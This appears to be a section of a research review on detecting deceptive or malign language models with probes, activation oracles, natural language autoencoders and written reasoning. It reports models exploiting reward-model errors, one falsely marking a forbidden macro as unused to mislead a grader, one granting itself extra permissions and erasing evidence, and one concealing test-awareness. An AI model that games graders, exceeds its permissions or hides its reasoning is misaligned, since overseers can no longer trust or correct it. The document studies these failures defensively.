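A probe trained on one model can't run directly on another, because the second model may have a different number of activations, and they may mean different things. *Rift* (2026) describes a way around this. The researchers ran the same 48 neutral prompts through every model, and described any other activation by how similar its direction was to the direction for each prompt. This gave them 48 comparable numbers in each model, whatever its size. They report that a probe trained on these numbers from one family of models can detect lies in another, and that the result held when they changed how they prompted the lies. They consider their evidence strongest for transfer between languages.

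In principle, the company could use this method to compare its answerer with its judge, since both can take the same 48 prompts as input. The method still wouldn't help with a judge-trainer that isn't a network.

The most direct test of Demski's proposal would train a detector on labelled answerers and then try it on the judge that trained them. The experiments above move detectors between tasks, styles or models that respond to people, but not from a model to the judge or reward model that trains it. Their results make it hard to believe that a shared detector would work at a new level without further labels. Kumar's probes failed when the kind of deception changed within a single model, and moving to the judge could change both the task and the network. But narrow training data may partly explain the failures, so they don't show that malign models at different levels have nothing in common.

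### Tools that describe activations in words

A probe needs labelled examples of the fault it is meant to detect. Newer tools use language models to describe activations in words, so an inspector can look for faults that nobody has labelled.

#### Activation Oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations. They insert the activations into the oracle's prompt in place of ordinary words and add a question, such as what the other model's secret word is. They trained the oracles on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after a set of activations.

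The hardest tests used models with extra training that the oracle had never seen. In one, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle found the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier tool that used internal information. In another, models had learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the oracle received activations from prompts that contained only a name. With the open models, it correctly answered roughly 14 per cent of questions about these people, compared with roughly 5 per cent for a model without the oracle training. With Claude Haiku 3.5, it answered 35 per cent correctly.

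These results show some transfer from a base model to altered copies of it. If the company had trained its answerer and judge from the same base model, one oracle might read both. Karvonen and colleagues mention earlier evidence that a model explains its own activations better than another model's, so an oracle for the answerer might do worse on a judge from a different family.

Activation oracles often guess when they should express uncertainty. A correct answer can also be misleading, because an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that text. An inspector who already has the transcript learns nothing from such an answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that this reconstruction also makes oracles hard to evaluate.

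#### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle only answers the questions people ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a tool from Anthropic that describes activations without a question. One language model writes a description z of an activation h, and a second one tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average error:

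L = E[ ‖h − rebuilt(z)‖² ]

The researchers report that this process recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in activations in the three Claude models they studied.

They tested the tool on the reward-exploiting model from one of the 2025 auditing games, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of 52 errors in reward models, and it had learned to exploit 47 of these errors. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly gave such recipes higher scores. An AI investigator with the tool could discover that the model was exploiting known errors without access to its training data. But a version of the tool that read a later layer revealed only separate habits, such as adding chocolate, and not the reason for them.

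In the company's terms, this model was an answerer that had learned about flaws in its judge. An investigator could read the answerer's activations to find out what it had learned, then test the judge for those flaws. This would be a different way to carry information between levels, because it wouldn't require malign answerers and malign judges to look alike.

The descriptions often contain false details. Given a text about Korean history, for instance, the tool named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the share of variation recovered measures how well lists of numbers match, not whether anything in the description is true.

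*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this concern on one published version of the tool. It compared descriptions using the part of the tool that rebuilds activations, in place of a human reader. The description of the right activation beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it beat the same description with one false claim in it in only 60.2 per cent of 35 comparisons, which is barely distinguishable from guessing given the standard error of 6.7 points. The false claims were all about the content of a conversation, which anyone could check from the transcript. Claims about a model's plans might be harder to verify.

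In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found ways to reduce the autoencoders' false claims and use information from several layers. Results on some tests got worse with longer training, perhaps because the details that help rebuild an activation aren't always the ones an auditor needs. In one test, the task was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. Neither improving the autoencoders nor training them beyond the first 100 steps affected the results. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. That would be a serious limitation, because people looking for malign models want to know how a model would behave in those circumstances.

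The tool also requires a lot of computation. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run on more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript. The company could screen everything with probes and use the tool only on the cases the probes flag.

Researchers have also tried to detect deception with *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations into features that people or models can label. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that adjusting features labelled as related to deception failed to prevent strategic lying in a game. It also reports some useful patterns in tests about insider trading. A feature's label is therefore only a hypothesis about what the feature does.

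### Planted faults and faults that arise in training

Most of these tests use planted faults, and Sheshadri and colleagues warned that these may be easier to find than faults that arise on their own. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) give strong evidence for this objection in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models with planted traits, such as false beliefs about baking or a love of cats. They ran each model and its original version on random web text, averaged the differences between the two versions' activations on the first five tokens, and converted the results into words and text.

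The results often revealed the planted trait, even though the web text was unrelated to it. Given these results and up to five questions to ask the models, an AI investigator identified the general subject of the training in 91 per cent of cases. An investigator without the results did so in 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

The traces probably appear because all the training examples for a trait share a theme, so a model can reduce its error by representing that theme all the time, even when it's irrelevant. When Minder and colleagues mixed in unrelated text, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of unrelated text and trait examples, the investigators' average grades were too low to show that they could identify even the general subject. The mixing also weakened the planted belief in some cases. The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no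 trace.

A detector's success on narrowly trained models may therefore be weak evidence that it would detect a malign objective that emerges over long and varied training. Some of the other experiments are less vulnerable to this objection. For example, Karvonen and colleagues used secret-word models whose extra training was 90 per cent general conversation.

Tests on planted models can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Did you lie?* found limited evidence that existing planted models believe the opposite of what they say. If training has made a model believe a false statement, the model isn't lying when it repeats it. A detector would then be correct to raise no alarm, but the test would count this as a failure.

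#### Evidence from ordinary training

Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders to investigate problems that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case where the model answered in Russian, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for bad training data, and they found questions translated into English but paired with untranslated answers.

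This mistake was harmless, but other cases are closer to what inspectors worry about. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a program without using a macro. It used one anyway and defined a variable in the program that falsely indicated it hadn't. The descriptions of its activations presented the variable as a way to mislead a presumed grader. Bazzani and Mossing recount a separate case in which an early version of the same model found a way to give itself extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. The descriptions characterised the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

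These cases show that the tool can help explain faults from ordinary training. The researchers chose transcripts that already looked strange, so we can't tell from these cases how many faults the tool would miss. The cases also don't establish that any of these models had a lasting objective of its own.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is another form of process-level evidence that anyone can read without access to activations. If the company's judge is a language model, the company could ask it to write reasons before each score. A reviewer could then object to a bad reason, such as favouring an answer because it was flattering, even if the score seemed right.

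This works only if the text includes the considerations that affect the score, which it sometimes does. *Did you lie?* relied on written reasoning to establish what its 13 models believed, and Gemini 4 Argon's remark about becoming a famous example of deception also came from text that people could read.

But models can leave important considerations out of what they write. In the macro case, Mythos Preview wrote down none of its apparent reasoning about the grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared written and internal signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests, reading its activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they found internal signs in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. For comparison, they found internal signs in 4 per cent of transcripts from real programming work,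 and those transcripts turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.

Nobody can check directly whether the model believed it was in a test, so the researchers changed things that should affect that belief. The internal signs of it became less common or stayed the same when they made test questions more realistic, and became more common when they added activations associated with tests. This supports using the measure to compare evaluations, but it doesn't show how confident the model was in any one of them.

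Internal evidence is sometimes less complete than the model's written output. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it wrote about being tested more often than its activations showed signs of this. The remark about being tested took up only a small part of a long response, so a sample of activations from 50 tokens could easily miss it. The company would do better to use both kinds of evidence.

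In another experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its standing instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took a description of its activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted it back into activations, and used the difference to alter the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, so the unmentioned reward did affect its answer. But the behaviour depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

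Training a model against any of these detectors can make the detector less reliable, because the training may remove the signs of a fault without removing the fault itself.

### Labelling and running malign hypotheses

These tools only partly remove two obstacles that Demski named in *Learning Normativity*. The first is that people can label only the models they understand. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this is already a problem for research. To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues think the field doesn't have them. They find several workarounds valuable but insufficient.

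Natural language autoencoders might help people label more complicated models. But the tool is also a learned model, and when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited the planted fault, they started training it from a copy of the suspect model. They suggest that it may describe activations honestly even if the original model would lie, because its training rewards complete descriptions. That is plausible, but the company would still be relying on a second unexamined model, like the separate screener that Demski rejected.

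Better tools would also not be enough for his proposal. In the comments on *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, he said he was trying to design a system for people who already had "magical transparency tools". Even with those tools, the system would have to generalise from people's verdicts. He left open whether some technology could remove that need by checking every hypothesis automatically, but current detectors make too many mistakes on new cases to do this.

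The other obstacle is that people may have to run a hypothesis to judge it. If it is a non-Cartesian daemon, running it can be enough to cause harm, however low its weight. Detectors based on activations have the same problem, because a network has no activations until it runs. Kumar's probes aren't applied until the last token of an answer. The company could hold back a written answer until a probe had checked it, but an agent that controls software might already have acted by then.

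The danger of running a suspect hypothesis to examine it depends on what the hypothesis can do. A network that only turns text into a score, on an isolated computer, has few ways to cause harm during the examination. A judge-trainer that runs its own code and starts training runs has many more. The company could replay a record of a finished run through another model, as *AgentDecept* did, but someone has to run the hypothesis first to get the record. Reading the weights would avoid running it, but researchers couldn't fully interpret even the small Sokoban agent that way.
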